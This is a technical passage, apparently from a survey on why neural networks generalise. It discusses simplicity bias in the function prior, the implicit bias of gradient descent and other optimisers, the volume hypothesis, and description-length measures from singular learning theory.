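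All the common functions had low Lempel–Ziv complexity. Valle Pérez and colleagues compute this by writing a function's 128 outputs as a string and cutting it into words from left to right. Each word ends as soon as it is no longer a copy of something earlier in the string. They average the word counts for the string and its reverse, then multiply by log₂ 128, which is 7. A string of zeros scores 7 by definition, a strictly alternating string scores 21, and a typical random string scores well over 100.

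### Why probable functions should be simple

The theoretical argument starts from a universal Turing machine that receives random bits as its program. The shortest program for an output x has K(x) bits. Random bits match that program with probability 2^(−K(x)), so the machine outputs x with at least that probability. In 1974 Leonid Levin proved the harder half of the coding theorem, which is that the probability of x is at most a constant factor larger than 2^(−K(x)).

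A neural network is not a universal computer. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, therefore derived a weaker result for any map that always produces an output, such as the map from weights to functions:

1. A program that contains the map can run through all the inputs and tabulate the probability P(x) of each output.
2. From this table, the program can build a code in which x takes about −log₂ P(x) bits.
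3. The program and the codeword together describe x, so K(x) is at most −log₂ P(x) plus the length of the program.

If the map has a short description, the program adds little, and a probable output must be simple. Replacing K with a computable estimate such as Lempel–Ziv complexity gives the working form of the law:

P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

The constants a and b depend on the map but not on f. Dingle and colleagues choose a so that the limit at the highest complexity equals one divided by the number of possible outputs, and they either set b to zero or fit it to a small sample.

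The law sets only an upper limit on a function's probability, so a simple function can still be improbable. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) points out that even a prior that gives all functions equal probability satisfies the law. The law therefore does not establish that networks favour any functions, but it implies that any they strongly favour will be simple.

Even that is not a proof for seven binary inputs. The instructions for running a network are short, but they could easily take more than the 128 bits needed to list a function's outputs. Dingle and colleagues acknowledge that constants like this are poorly understood, and rely on tests. They found the predicted pattern in models of RNA folding, daily biological rhythms and financial trading. They also tested a map built from a 32 × 32 matrix of random numbers. More than half of the inputs mapped to fewer than 0.1% of the outputs,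 but these favoured outputs were not especially simple. This fits the theory, because a description of that map has to include the whole matrix.

### Changing the strength of the bias

A network could have a simplicity bias and generalise for some other reason. Mingard and colleagues tested this by varying the strength of the bias. They used a network with ten layers of 40 units and the tanh function, which squashes each unit's total into the range from −1 to 1, and estimated P(f) from 100 million random draws of the weights. A scale, σ, sets the spread of these weights. At σ = 1, P(f) resembled that of a ReLU network. Larger scales push a deep tanh network into a "chaotic" regime, where small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. By σ = 8, the simplicity bias was much weaker.

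They then trained both versions on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no mistakes, and tested them on the other 64. They repeated this from 1,000 random starts for each target. On simple targets, the σ = 1 network made far fewer test errors. It usually learned a function simpler than the target, while the σ = 8 network usually learned one more complex. On very complex targets, both did badly.

The σ = 8 network did badly even though Mingard and colleagues estimate that its simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. Such a bias can be outweighed because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ. Dingle and colleagues warn that complex outputs can be more probable in total even when each one is less probable than each simple output.

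If P(f) is proportional to 2^(−K), the falling probability of each function cancels the growing number of functions as K rises, and a random network is about equally likely to have any level of complexity. Mingard and colleagues found roughly this at σ = 1. If P(f) is proportional to 2^(−αK) with α below 1, the total probability at complexity K grows as 2^((1−α)K), so most random networks compute complex functions. The factor of 10²⁵ at σ = 8 is about 2⁸³, less than the factor of about 2¹²⁰ needed for full cancellation over the whole range.

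To estimate roughly how this affects learning, suppose the target has a complexity of 30 bits, there are N possible inputs, and each training label rules out half of the remaining complex functions. The target then outweighs all the complex functions that still fit, combined, once the number of labels exceeds about 30α + (1 − α)N, plus a small correction.

| Strength of bias, α | Random networks in the simpler half of the range, 7 binary inputs | Labels needed, 7 binary inputs | Labels needed, 20 binary inputs |
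|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 37 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 1.2% | 44 | 105,000 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 4 billion | 81 | 524,000 |

Mingard and colleagues argue that even a slightly weaker bias than 2^(−K) would probably make a network overfit. On this calculation, a learner with seven input variables would need only a few extra labels, but one with 20 would need labels for a tenth of all possible inputs.

Mingard and colleagues also used the prior to predict how complex the functions learned in training would be. For each level of complexity, they multiplied the total prior probability of the functions at that level by the chance that the most accurate of them would fit m random examples. A function with error ε fits all m with probability (1 − ε)ᵐ. The predicted range of complexities was close to that of the trained networks for three targets and several training set sizes. The prediction assumes that the probability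 of training reaching a function that fits the data is proportional to P(f), which may not hold for every network.

### From the prior to a limit on test error

Adding up P(f) over all the functions that fit a training set S gives P(S), the probability that a network with random weights fits it. Since any prior can serve as a code, −log₂ P(S) is also the number of bits that the training labels take under the network's prior. Valle Pérez and colleagues put this quantity into a PAC-Bayes bound. If a learner picks a function in proportion to P(f) from those that fit m examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ its expected error ε satisfies

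−ln(1 − ε) ≤ (ln(1/P(S)) + ln(2m/δ)) / (m − 1)

When ε is small, the left side is close to ε, so the limit on the error is roughly the code length per training label, in nats. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) notes that a simple target has a relatively large share of the prior, which raises P(S) and lowers the limit.

Valle Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, proved a version that covers nearly every function such a learner might pick, not just the average. They also showed that a PAC-Bayes bound on functions is always at least as tight as the corresponding bound on weights, because it has no penalty for choosing among weight settings that compute the same function.

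For thousands of images, P(S) is far too small to estimate by counting. Valle Pérez and colleagues instead approximated it with a Gaussian process, which describes the random outputs of an infinitely wide network. They used 10,000 training images from each of three collections, including Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures. They merged the ten classes of each collection into two, so random guessing would be wrong 50% of the time.

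| Network and data | Test error | Limit from P(S) |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, MNIST | 2.3% | 13.4% |
| Convolutional, Fashion-MNIST | 7.1% | 17.5% |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 32.0% | 48.5% |
| Plain, MNIST | 3.1% | 16.9% |
| Plain, Fashion-MNIST | 7.0% | 18.8% |
| Plain, CIFAR-10 | 34.1% | 51.8% |

The limits put the three collections in the right order, and they rose along with the test error when the researchers randomised some of the labels. Working backwards from the convolutional network's limit on MNIST gives a P(S) of about 10⁻⁶²⁰. The labels therefore take about 2,100 bits under the prior, compared with 10,000 if listed directly. On CIFAR-10, the same calculation gives about 9,600 bits for the convolutional network and 10,500 for the plain network. The estimated prior barely compressed these labels, if at all, although both networks classified about two thirds of the test images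 correctly.

The limits also depend on the assumed spread of the weights. When Valle Pérez and colleagues used the spread they had measured in trained networks, the limits rose above 50%, even when all the labels were correct. The theorem covers only a learner that picks among the functions that fit the training data with probability exactly proportional to P(f), as Louis (2025) stresses in *Inductive bias and feature-learning, two challenges understanding DNNs*. Applying it to gradient descent therefore relies on experiments.

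### Do the Boolean results extend to larger problems?

In the *Peer Review File* that *Nature Communications* published for the paper by Mingard and colleagues, one referee called a ten-layer network with seven binary inputs "extremely unrealistic" and never accepted it as evidence about deep learning. The authors compared the network to the Ising model, which physicists use to study magnetism although it leaves out most of the detail of real magnets. The network can compute all 2¹²⁸ Boolean functions of its inputs and can easily overfit, so why it generalises still needs explaining.

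They also added a test with 128 binary inputs. An ordinary network generalised on simple functions, but networks with a slightly larger weight scale did not generalise at all, and no network generalised on complex functions. This test answers the referee better than the analogy does. Its results also match the rough calculation above, since a slightly weaker bias harms generalisation far more when there are more possible inputs.

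The evidence from images is weaker. Mingard and colleagues trained plain tanh networks on 1,000 images from MNIST and 5,000 from CIFAR-10, and test error rose with both the weight scale and the number of layers. For 1,000 MNIST images, they also drew 20,000 sets of random weights at each of two scales, and the larger scale gave more complex functions. But here they measured complexity by the critical sample ratio, roughly the share of images that have a near neighbour with a different label. This measures how densely the boundaries between classes are packed, not description length. They also could not calculate how well functions at each level of complexity fit the data. The image results therefore agree with the Boolean ones, but they don't test whether the bias towards simple functions cancels the growth in the number of functions as complexity increases.

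A second referee doubted that much was left to explain. For infinitely wide networks, theorists can already calculate the test error from how well the target aligns with the functions that the network learns most easily. Mingard and colleagues replied that such calculations do not explain why the target aligns with those functions. They argued that explaining this requires looking at the functions that the network could have reached but didn't.

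That referee also asked about ReLU networks, which generalised worse at larger weight scales when trained with a squared-error loss, although the scale barely changes their prior. The weight scale can therefore affect generalisation without changing P(f) much. This effect probably doesn't explain the main tanh results, which came from training with cross-entropy loss, because ReLU networks trained with that loss still did well at larger scales.

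### Simple by which measure?

Mingard and colleagues say there is nothing fundamental about Lempel–Ziv complexity. Valle Pérez and colleagues had found similar patterns with other measures, including the size of a function's smallest logical formula and its sensitivity (how often changing one input changes the output). The measures give similar results for most functions that random networks produce, but they can differ sharply for others, such as the parity function, which returns 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. Parity has a very short program, but it is as sensitive as a function can be, because changing any single input changes the output.

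Standard networks have difficulty learning parity, which has a short program but changes its output whenever any one input bit flips. They therefore seem to favour low sensitivity more than short programs. This is consistent with the coding argument, which allows simple functions to be improbable. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (2019) reports that many other maps also have simple but improbable outputs.

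No computable learner can favour every pattern that has a short program. *Solomonoff induction* gives a proof based on an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor, one can build a sequence by always choosing a next bit that the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. A program can generate this sequence, but the predictor never learns it. A network's bias can therefore match Kolmogorov complexity only in part, and only experiments can show which simple functions it favours.

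### The parts that produce the bias

Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) found in *Neural Redshift* that not all networks are biased towards simplicity. They drew random weights for networks with two inputs and plotted each network's output as a greyscale image. They then measured how high the image's frequencies were, how high an order of polynomial was needed to describe it, and how well it compressed. The three measures agreed closely.

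ReLU networks computed simple functions at every depth and weight scale. With tanh, Gaussian or sine units, complexity rose steeply with both depth and weight scale. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, kept complexity low for every type of unit. Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals in each layer to a standard mean and spread, removed the effect of the weight scale. Multiplying signals together, as transformers do, raised complexity. Width did not affect complexity, which may partly explain why adding units to a network need not make it overfit.

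Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference between low and high frequencies. With random weights, its output looked like noise. Gradient descent could train it, but it was useless in practice.

A bias towards simplicity does not help when the target is complex. In one task, networks had to sum several whole numbers and classify the remainder after dividing by 10, 7 or 4. The target varies more rapidly when the divisor is smaller. ReLU networks could fit the training data for all three divisors but generalised only for 10. Some networks with other types of unit generalised for all three after researchers tuned a constant to raise the complexity of the functions they were biased towards. Others failed even with tuning, so a bias towards the right level of complexity was not enough.

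The same components mattered in an untrained GPT-2, a transformer language model. Teney and colleagues generated 1,000 sequences of 100 tokens, each from new random weights. The sequences were fairly compressible, and changing the type of unit had broadly the same effect as in the small networks. Teney and colleagues suggest that ReLU and residual connections became popular partly because researchers kept whatever worked on real data. If so, human selection partly explains the match between networks and data.

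P(f) describes networks before training, and it is less clear how much of the bias survives training. Teney and colleagues found that architectures that computed more complex functions with random weights also tended to do so after training. When they started a simplicity-biased network from weights that computed a complex function, training did not end at a complex solution, so they attribute the bias to the architecture rather than the initial weights. However, *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) reports that a deep network can fit its training data perfectly and still retain traces of its initial weights.

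## Which solutions does gradient descent prefer, and are they simple?

The function prior describes a network before training. Gradient descent ends at one of the many weight settings that fit the data, and the way it moves can favour some over others. Researchers call this an implicit bias because nobody added it deliberately. They know exactly what the bias is for linear models, but have only partial results for deep networks, mostly about the size of the weights or the rank of a matrix. Only some of these results imply that the solution has a short description.

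### The smallest solution that fits

Linear regression predicts a number from an input x by computing w·x, the sum of each input value times its weight. With more weights than examples, there are usually infinitely many weight settings that fit every label exactly. Take the loss L(w) = ½ Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)². Its gradient is

∇L(w) = Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ

Each step therefore adds a multiple of each training input to the weights. If the weights start at zero, they are always a weighted sum of the training inputs.

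Suppose training ends at weights w* that fit all the examples, and let v be any other weights that fit. Both make the same predictions on the training inputs, so v − w* is perpendicular to each of those inputs, and hence to w*, which is a sum of them. By Pythagoras' theorem,

‖v‖² = ‖w*‖² + ‖v − w*‖²

so v is longer than w*. Gradient descent has found the fitting solution with the smallest Euclidean norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017), in *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, use the same argument for matrices. From any other starting point, Vardi notes, training ends at the fitting solution nearest to the start.

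Suppose the only training input is (1, 2) and its label is 5, so any weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fit. With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent goes from (0, 0) to (0.5, 1) and then to (0.75, 1.5), halving the error each time. It converges to (1, 2), which has a norm of about 2.24. The weights (0, 2.5) also fit, and they have a slightly larger norm of 2.5 but only one nonzero weight.

That difference matters more when there are many weights. Suppose a solution uses only three of 1,000 inputs. Specifying which three takes about 27 bits, and their weights take another 48 bits at 16 bits each. The minimum-norm solution typically uses all 1,000 inputs, which takes 16,000 bits at the same precision, so the solution with the smallest norm need not have the shortest description.

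The norm also depends on the units. If we measure the first input in units a tenth of the size, the training input becomes (10, 2). Gradient descent now finds the smallest weights with 10w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, which in the old units are about (4.81, 0.10). The data and the available functions are the same, but the chosen function now relies almost entirely on the first input instead of mostly on the second. Sterkenburg and colleagues therefore say that we have to explain why models with a low norm in a particular parametrisation tend to be good, not just why low-norm models do.

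### Squared weights and sparse solutions

Changing how a model represents its weights can turn the preference for small norms into one for few non-zero weights. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, write each weight as a difference of squares:

wᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ²

All the u's and v's start at the same value α, so the model's predictions start at zero whatever α is. The model can still represent every linear function. But gradient descent now adjusts u and v, and each of these changes at a rate proportional to its current size. With one training example and very small steps, solving the equations gives

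wᵢ = 2α² sinh(2s·xᵢ)

where s grows as training corrects the error. The function sinh z is close to z when z is small and grows exponentially when z is large. If α is large, a small s is enough to fit the label, so the weights are nearly proportional to the inputs, as in ordinary regression. If α is tiny, s has to become large, and the weight on the larger input pulls exponentially ahead of the other.

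| Starting size α | Final weights for w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 |
|---|---|
| 10 | (1.00, 2.00) |
| 1 | (0.92, 2.04) |
| 0.1 | (0.16, 2.42) |
| 0.01 | (0.02, 2.49) |

As α shrinks to zero, the weights approach (0, 2.5), which minimises |w₁| + |w₂|. Woodworth and colleagues prove that, for any number of examples, training finds the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm when α is large and the one with the smallest sum of absolute weights, known as the ℓ₁ norm, when α is tiny. The proof assumes that the steps are infinitely small and that training reaches a perfect fit. Solutions with a small ℓ₁ norm tend to be sparse, meaning that most weights are zero, though they are not always the sparsest that fit.

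Sparse solutions predict better if the true rule is sparse. When only r of d inputs matter, the minimum-ℓ₁-norm solution needs roughly r log d examples to generalise, up to a constant factor. The minimum-Euclidean-norm solution needs a number proportional to d, and with fewer it fits the training data perfectly but does not generalise. Gradient descent may need exponentially small initial weights to get close to the minimum-ℓ₁-norm solution, although deeper versions of the model get there with larger ones. Vardi adds that large steps can lead to the minimum-ℓ₁-norm solution in cases where small steps lead to the minimum-Euclidean-norm solution.

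Woodworth and colleagues found a similar dependence on the starting scale in ReLU networks. When the initial weights are large, a network behaves like a linear model whose features stay fixed during training (the kernel regime), but when they are small, the features adapt to the data (the rich regime). They argue that the rich regime is more relevant to explaining deep learning's success.

### Low rank, and why a norm may not describe it

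Matrix completion is the task of filling in the missing entries of a table. This is only possible if the table has some structure, and it is usually assumed to have low rank. In a table of rank 1, every entry is the product of a number for its row and a number for its column. A table of rank r is a sum of r tables of rank 1. Specifying an arbitrary 100 × 100 table takes 10,000 numbers, but 975 are enough if its rank is 5.

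One can treat the table as a two-layer linear network, W = W₂W₁, and train the two factors on the known entries. Gunasekar and colleagues studied a related task, in which each measurement is a weighted sum of the entries. From 300 measurements, gradient descent recovered 50 × 50 matrices of rank 2, although the factors were large enough to produce matrices of full rank. It did so only when it started close to zero and took small steps. The researchers conjectured that gradient descent minimises the nuclear norm, which is the sum of a matrix's singular values. Each singular value measures the strength of one of the patterns that make up the matrix. The researchers proved the conjecture only for measurements whose matrices commute, meaning that their product is the same in either order.

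In *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (Arora, Hu and colleagues, 2019), networks with three or four layers filled in 100 × 100 tables more accurately than two-layer ones when few entries were known. In that setting, the solutions did not have the smallest nuclear norm. They had a lower effective rank instead, and more so with greater depth. The analysis explains why. In a network with N layers, each singular value σ changes at a rate proportional to

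σ^(2 − 2/N)

With a single layer the exponent is zero, so a pattern's size has no effect on its growth. With two layers the exponent is 1, and with three it is 4/3, so strong patterns grow faster than weak ones and the gap between them widens.

*Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* (Li, Luo and Lyu, 2020) works out the timing for a symmetric two-layer network trained on the whole table. If all the singular values start at a tiny α, a pattern of strength μ appears quite suddenly at a time of about ln(1/α)/(2μ). If α is one millionth, patterns of strength 10, 5 and 1 appear at times 0.7, 1.4 and 6.9. The rank of the solution therefore rises one step at a time.

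Li and colleagues give evidence that, for partly observed tables, gradient descent from a vanishingly small start matches a procedure they call greedy low-rank learning. The procedure first looks for a fit of rank 1, then raises the allowed rank by one whenever it gets stuck short of the best possible fit. This is close to the search that tries short hypotheses first, with rank in place of length. But because the procedure is greedy, it isn't guaranteed to stop at the lowest rank that fits.

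Li and colleagues also refute the nuclear-norm conjecture with a 4 × 4 matrix whose six known entries are all 1 or 100. Gradient descent completes it as a rank-1 matrix with a nuclear norm of 20,002, although a rank-2 matrix with a nuclear norm of 400 also fits the known entries. The rank-1 matrix contains entries of 10,000, while the rank-2 matrix contains only 1s and 100s. It's not obvious which has the shorter description, since that depends on whether the code describes matrices by their patterns or by their entries.

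Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, go further, with a 2 × 2 table:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | w (missing) | 1 |
| Row 2 | 1 | 0 |

Setting w = 0 minimises the nuclear and Euclidean norms, and minimising any other norm also keeps w bounded. The completed table has determinant 0·w − 1·1 = −1, whatever w is. But in their idealised version of training, the determinant of the learned table W cannot change sign, and with random starts it is positive at least half the time. When it is positive, training can approach the known entries only if w grows without limit. For example, once training has brought the two 1s to 0.99 and the 0 to 0.01, w must exceed 98 to keep the determinant positive. Every norm therefore goes to infinity, while the table gets ever closer to one of rank 1.

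Razin and Cohen suggest that rank describes the bias better than any norm, and they found a similar preference for low rank in a class of non-linear networks. But Vardi cites a proof that gradient descent does not favour low-rank weight matrices in two-layer ReLU networks trained with squared error on small data sets. For a single ReLU unit, no useful formula in the weights can predict which fitting solution gradient descent will reach, although the norm of that solution is at most twice the minimum.

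### The widest margin

Classifiers usually train with a logistic or cross-entropy loss, which no finite weights can bring to zero. Once a linear classifier gets every training example right, scaling up its weights lowers the loss further, so the weights grow forever and only their direction matters. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove that the direction converges to the one with the largest margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training example. For two classes labelled +1 and −1, this is the direction of the weights that solve

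minimise ‖w‖² subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every i

The theorem holds from any starting point, provided that some linear classifier separates the classes, the loss has an exponential tail and the steps are small enough. With such a loss, an example's contribution to the gradient shrinks exponentially with its distance from the boundary, so eventually only the nearest examples affect the weights.

Convergence to the best direction is extremely slow. After t steps, the loss is about 1/t, but the distance from the best direction is still about 1/log t. Halving that distance requires squaring the number of steps, say from a thousand to a million. Soudry and colleagues think this helps explain why test results can keep improving long after the training error reaches zero. Vardi adds that a classifier can generalise well much earlier, once it has a reasonable margin on most of the examples.

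Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extend the result to networks in which multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by c^L. A ReLU network with L layers and no added constants has this property, so doubling every weight in a three-layer network multiplies its output by eight. They define the normalised margin as

min over i of yᵢΦ(θ; xᵢ) / ‖θ‖^L

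where Φ(θ; x) is the network's output. Once the loss is low enough for every training example to be right, a smoothed version of this margin never decreases. In the limit, the direction of the weights satisfies the first-order (KKT) conditions for the largest margin. These are the counterpart of a slope of zero, and Vardi warns that a point can satisfy them without being even a local optimum.

In 2022, Vardi wrote that networks without this scaling property were poorly understood. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Cai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) now covers many of them, including networks with residual connections. Its result holds only if training begins from a sufficiently small loss and the network is nearly homogeneous, and it again concerns only first-order conditions.

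### Other optimisers, other margins

Most large language models are trained with Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately, or with newer methods such as Muon, which treats each weight matrix as a whole. *Flavors of Margin* (2024) shows that descent methods that measure step size differently tend towards different margins. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) extends this result to commonly used optimisers. Adam tends towards a large margin relative to the largest single weight, and Muon towards a large margin relative to the spectral norm of the weight matrices, which is the most that a matrix can stretch any input.

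The effect is visible in a classifier trained on one example, the input (1, 2) with label +1. Each solution in the table is scaled to output 1 on that example.

| Method | Quantity kept small | Weights | Output for the new input (3, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Euclidean norm | (0.20, 0.40) | −0.20 |
| Adam | largest weight | (0.33, 0.33) | +0.33 |
| Coordinate descent | sum of absolute weights | (0, 0.50) | −1.00 |

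All three classifiers fit the data, but the one trained with Adam puts the new input in a different class from the other two. Of the three training methods, only coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time, favours sparse weights. Adam does almost the opposite and favours weights of equal size.

Gronich and Vardi's theorem applies only to two-class problems and smooth homogeneous networks, which rules out ordinary ReLU units. It assumes infinitely small steps, a learning rate that falls over time, and weights that settle into a direction with a positive margin. It therefore describes the end of an idealised training run, whereas language model training usually stops long before the model fits all its data.

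*The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compares gradient descent and Adam on two-layer ReLU networks trained to separate clusters of points. Gradient descent learned a straight boundary, while Adam learned a curved one that was closer to the best possible. The simpler boundary was worse here, although the paper notes that a simplicity bias can help when new data come from the same source as the training data.

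### What networks learn first

The margin theorems describe where training ends, while other results concern the order in which networks learn. Devansh Arpit and colleagues, in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017), trained networks on images with some labels randomised. Accuracy on clean validation images peaked early, before the networks had memorised the random labels. The critical sample ratio, which estimates how densely the boundaries between classes are packed, rose during training.

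In *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019), Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues compared networks with linear classifiers on the same two-class tasks. Early in training, nearly all the information that a network's predictions gave about the labels was also in the linear classifier's predictions. The network later learned more, but it retained this shared information even after it fitted all the training data. Learning a simple rule first can help explain why networks generalise at the end of training only if they retain that rule as they go on to memorise.

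In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2019), Nasim Rahaman and colleagues trained a ReLU network to fit a sum of ten sine waves and tracked how much of each wave it had learned. The network learned the low-frequency waves first, even when the high-frequency ones had larger amplitudes. This preference is called spectral bias. Random changes to the trained weights also distorted the low-frequency waves less, so those parts of the function need less precise weights and therefore fewer bits.

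Newer work finds that simplified transformers also learn in stages. In *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026), an attention model trained by gradient descent learns one feature at a time, always the strongest one left, and uses a new attention head for each. The loss stays flat and then drops suddenly as each head becomes active. But *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) shows that the stages depend on the optimiser, since a simplified version of Muon removes them both in this kind of model and in deep linear networks.

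"Simple" means something different in each of these experiments, and none of them measured description length. A sine wave that repeats 50 times takes barely more bits to specify than one that repeats five times, but a network learns it much later. A more extreme case is sparse parity, the parity function applied to only k of the n input bits. For k = 10 and n = 100, specifying which 10 input bits matter takes only 44 bits, so a parity rule that fits about 3,350 examples would be guaranteed a true error of at most 1%. According to *Sometimes less is more* (2026), standard networks can learn sparse parities, but the number of training steps grows as n to a power proportional to k. If that power were k itself, this case would take 10²⁰ steps, so gradient descent would almost never reach the function despite its short description.

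### From small weights to few bits

A sparse vector or a low-rank matrix takes fewer numbers to write down, so it has a short description if each number needs only moderate precision. The theorem about short codewords then applies. Researchers have proved that gradient descent finds such solutions in some linear models, but it is still uncertain whether it does so in other models.

A wide margin also gives linear classifiers a short description. Suppose that every training input has length at most R and lies at least γ from the boundary. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, one can project the weights and inputs onto on the order of (R/γ)² ln n random directions and still classify all n training inputs correctly. If the directions are fixed in advance, the description needs only that many numbers, however many weights the original classifier had. The projected classifier differs slightly from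 the original, but the two will usually agree on new inputs well away from the boundary. One has to check how common those inputs are.

For deep networks the link is much weaker. Vardi says it is unclear whether generalisation bounds based on margins and norms are tight enough to match practice. Sterkenburg and colleagues note that such bounds rely on uniform convergence, and so run into the problem that Nagarajan and Kolter found. A first-order condition on the direction of the weights does not by itself show that the margin is large, let alone that the function has a short description.

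Smoothness is the least reliable of these substitutes. A function of one variable with no frequency above K needs only 2K + 1 coefficients. But a function of the 2,352 numbers in a cropped CIFAR-10 image can need 3²³⁵² coefficients, even with frequencies of at most 1 in each number, so a smooth function of an image can still have an enormous description. Spectral bias may well help networks to generalise, but the theorem about short descriptions does not apply to a function just because it is smooth.

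*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* compares networks with compression more directly. On a partly artificial benchmark, networks moved from simple features to complex ones as the training data grew, in the same order as an ideal two-part code would. The match is suggestive but nearly circular, because the paper measures description length by how fast networks learn.

Gradient descent, Adam and Muon favour different margins, yet practitioners use all of them to train networks that predict well. This is evidence against any one norm being the main reason that networks generalise. The choice of optimiser can still affect how well a network generalises, as it did with the clusters. But whatever lets networks generalise at all probably does not depend on a preference that only one optimiser has. Experiments that find fitting weights without gradient descent can test this more directly.

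## Would networks generalise without gradient descent?

The most direct test, guess and check, uses no gradients. It draws all of a network's weights at random and redraws them until the network fits the training data. Because it keeps the first setting that fits, it adds no bias among the settings that do. If the resulting networks predict well, the reason must lie in the architecture and the distribution of the random weights.

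*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) defines the volume of a group of weight settings as the probability that guess and check ends with one of them. According to the volume hypothesis, among the settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well have far more volume than those that don't. If this is true, almost any search that isn't designed to find bad solutions will end at a good one, and gradient descent matters mainly because it is fast.

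Some solutions fit the training data but generalise badly. *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) found that a version of LeNet, a small convolutional network, with more than 10,000 weights could fit a handful of training images perfectly while getting all 10,000 test images wrong. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) calls such solutions "poisoned" and finds that they have much smaller volumes than solutions that generalise well. That would explain why ordinary training never ends at one.

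### From volume to description length

Guess and check also gives a way to describe the network it finds. If a sender and a receiver agree on a random seed before seeing the data, they can generate the same numbered list of weight settings, and the sender only has to transmit the number of the first one that fits. If a fraction P(S) of all settings fits the training set S, that number is typically around 1/P(S), which takes about −log₂ P(S) bits to send. Valle Pérez and colleagues used this code length to calculate their limits on test error.

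P(S) also indicates when good solutions outnumber bad ones. A network with a true error of 10% fits 1,000 independent examples with probability about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶. So on average, at most that share of all weight settings fits the data despite having a true error of 10% or more. If the share that fits is 10⁻³⁰, nearly all the settings that fit must have a true error below 10%. With random labels and two classes, only about 10⁻³⁰¹ of the settings fit, so the argument gives no guarantee.

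*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* treats the hypothesis as a consequence of simplicity bias, not a rival explanation. Whether a weight setting generalises depends partly on the labels of new examples. If we reversed all the labels outside the training set, the settings that generalised well would generalise badly, but their volumes would stay the same. Settings that generalise therefore have a large volume only if the architecture favours functions like the target.

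### Wide basins and few digits

An older argument, based on minimum description length, concerns the region around a single solution. In 1993, Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp proposed limiting the information in a network's weights by adding noise to them during training. In 1997, Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber argued for seeking "flat minima", wide regions of weight space in which the error hardly changes.

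Suppose a weight lies between −1 and 1. If the network works equally well when we move that weight by 0.1 in either direction, we only need to say which of ten intervals the weight lies in, which takes 3.3 bits. If the weight can move by only 0.001, there are 1,000 intervals and we need 10 bits. A solution in a wide basin therefore has a shorter description than one in a narrow basin.

Laurent Dinh and colleagues objected in 2017 that one can change the width of a basin without changing the function. Take a network with one ReLU unit, whose output for a positive input x is w₂w₁x. Setting both weights to 1 gives the same output for every input as setting w₁ to 100 and w₂ to 0.01. But adding 0.01 to w₂ raises the output by 1% in the first case and doubles it in the second. Rescaling the layers of a ReLU network in this way can make almost any solution look as sharp as one likes, so a sharp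 minimum can generalise just as well as a flat one.

This is a serious problem for anyone who measures sharpness at the weights where training stopped. It matters less for description length, because a function's shortest description can use whichever rescaled version takes the fewest digits. The volume hypothesis also avoids the problem if we fix the distribution of the weights in advance, since a function's volume then includes all its rescaled versions.

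### How fast the volume shrinks

Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, describes a basin by how its volume shrinks as we demand a lower loss. Let V(ε) be the volume of the weights around a solution whose loss is at most ε higher than the solution's own. For small ε,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (ln(1/ε))^(m − 1)

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, c is a constant, and m is a whole number that sets the size of a smaller correction. If we ignore that correction, each halving of ε divides the volume by 2^λ, so describing a point in the basin takes λ more bits. Rescaling the layers multiplies the volume by the same factor at every ε, which changes c but not λ, so Dinh and colleagues' objection doesn't apply to λ.

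For a network with two weights, λ is 1 if the loss rises like a bowl in every direction. If only one of the weights affects the loss, the basin is a long valley and λ is ½. More complicated shapes can have even lower values. For a bowl in d dimensions, λ is d/2, which gives the classical code length of (d/2) log₂ n. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) extends this to neural networks by proving that a two-part code exists that needs only about λ log₂ n bits beyond the unavoidable noise. The proof assumes independent data from a source that the network can represent exactly. A network with many redundant weights can have a λ far below d/2, and so a much shorter description than its size suggests.

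Nobody knows how to calculate λ for a large language model, so Urdshals and colleagues estimated it. They let the weights wander around the trained solution in small, noisy gradient steps and measured how much the loss rose on average. They then checked the estimates against compression, using Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights at many points during training. For each model, they looked for the smallest number of permitted values to which they could round the weights without raising the loss by more than 0.5. The theory suggests that the number of bits per weight should be about

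(λ/d) log₂(1/ε)

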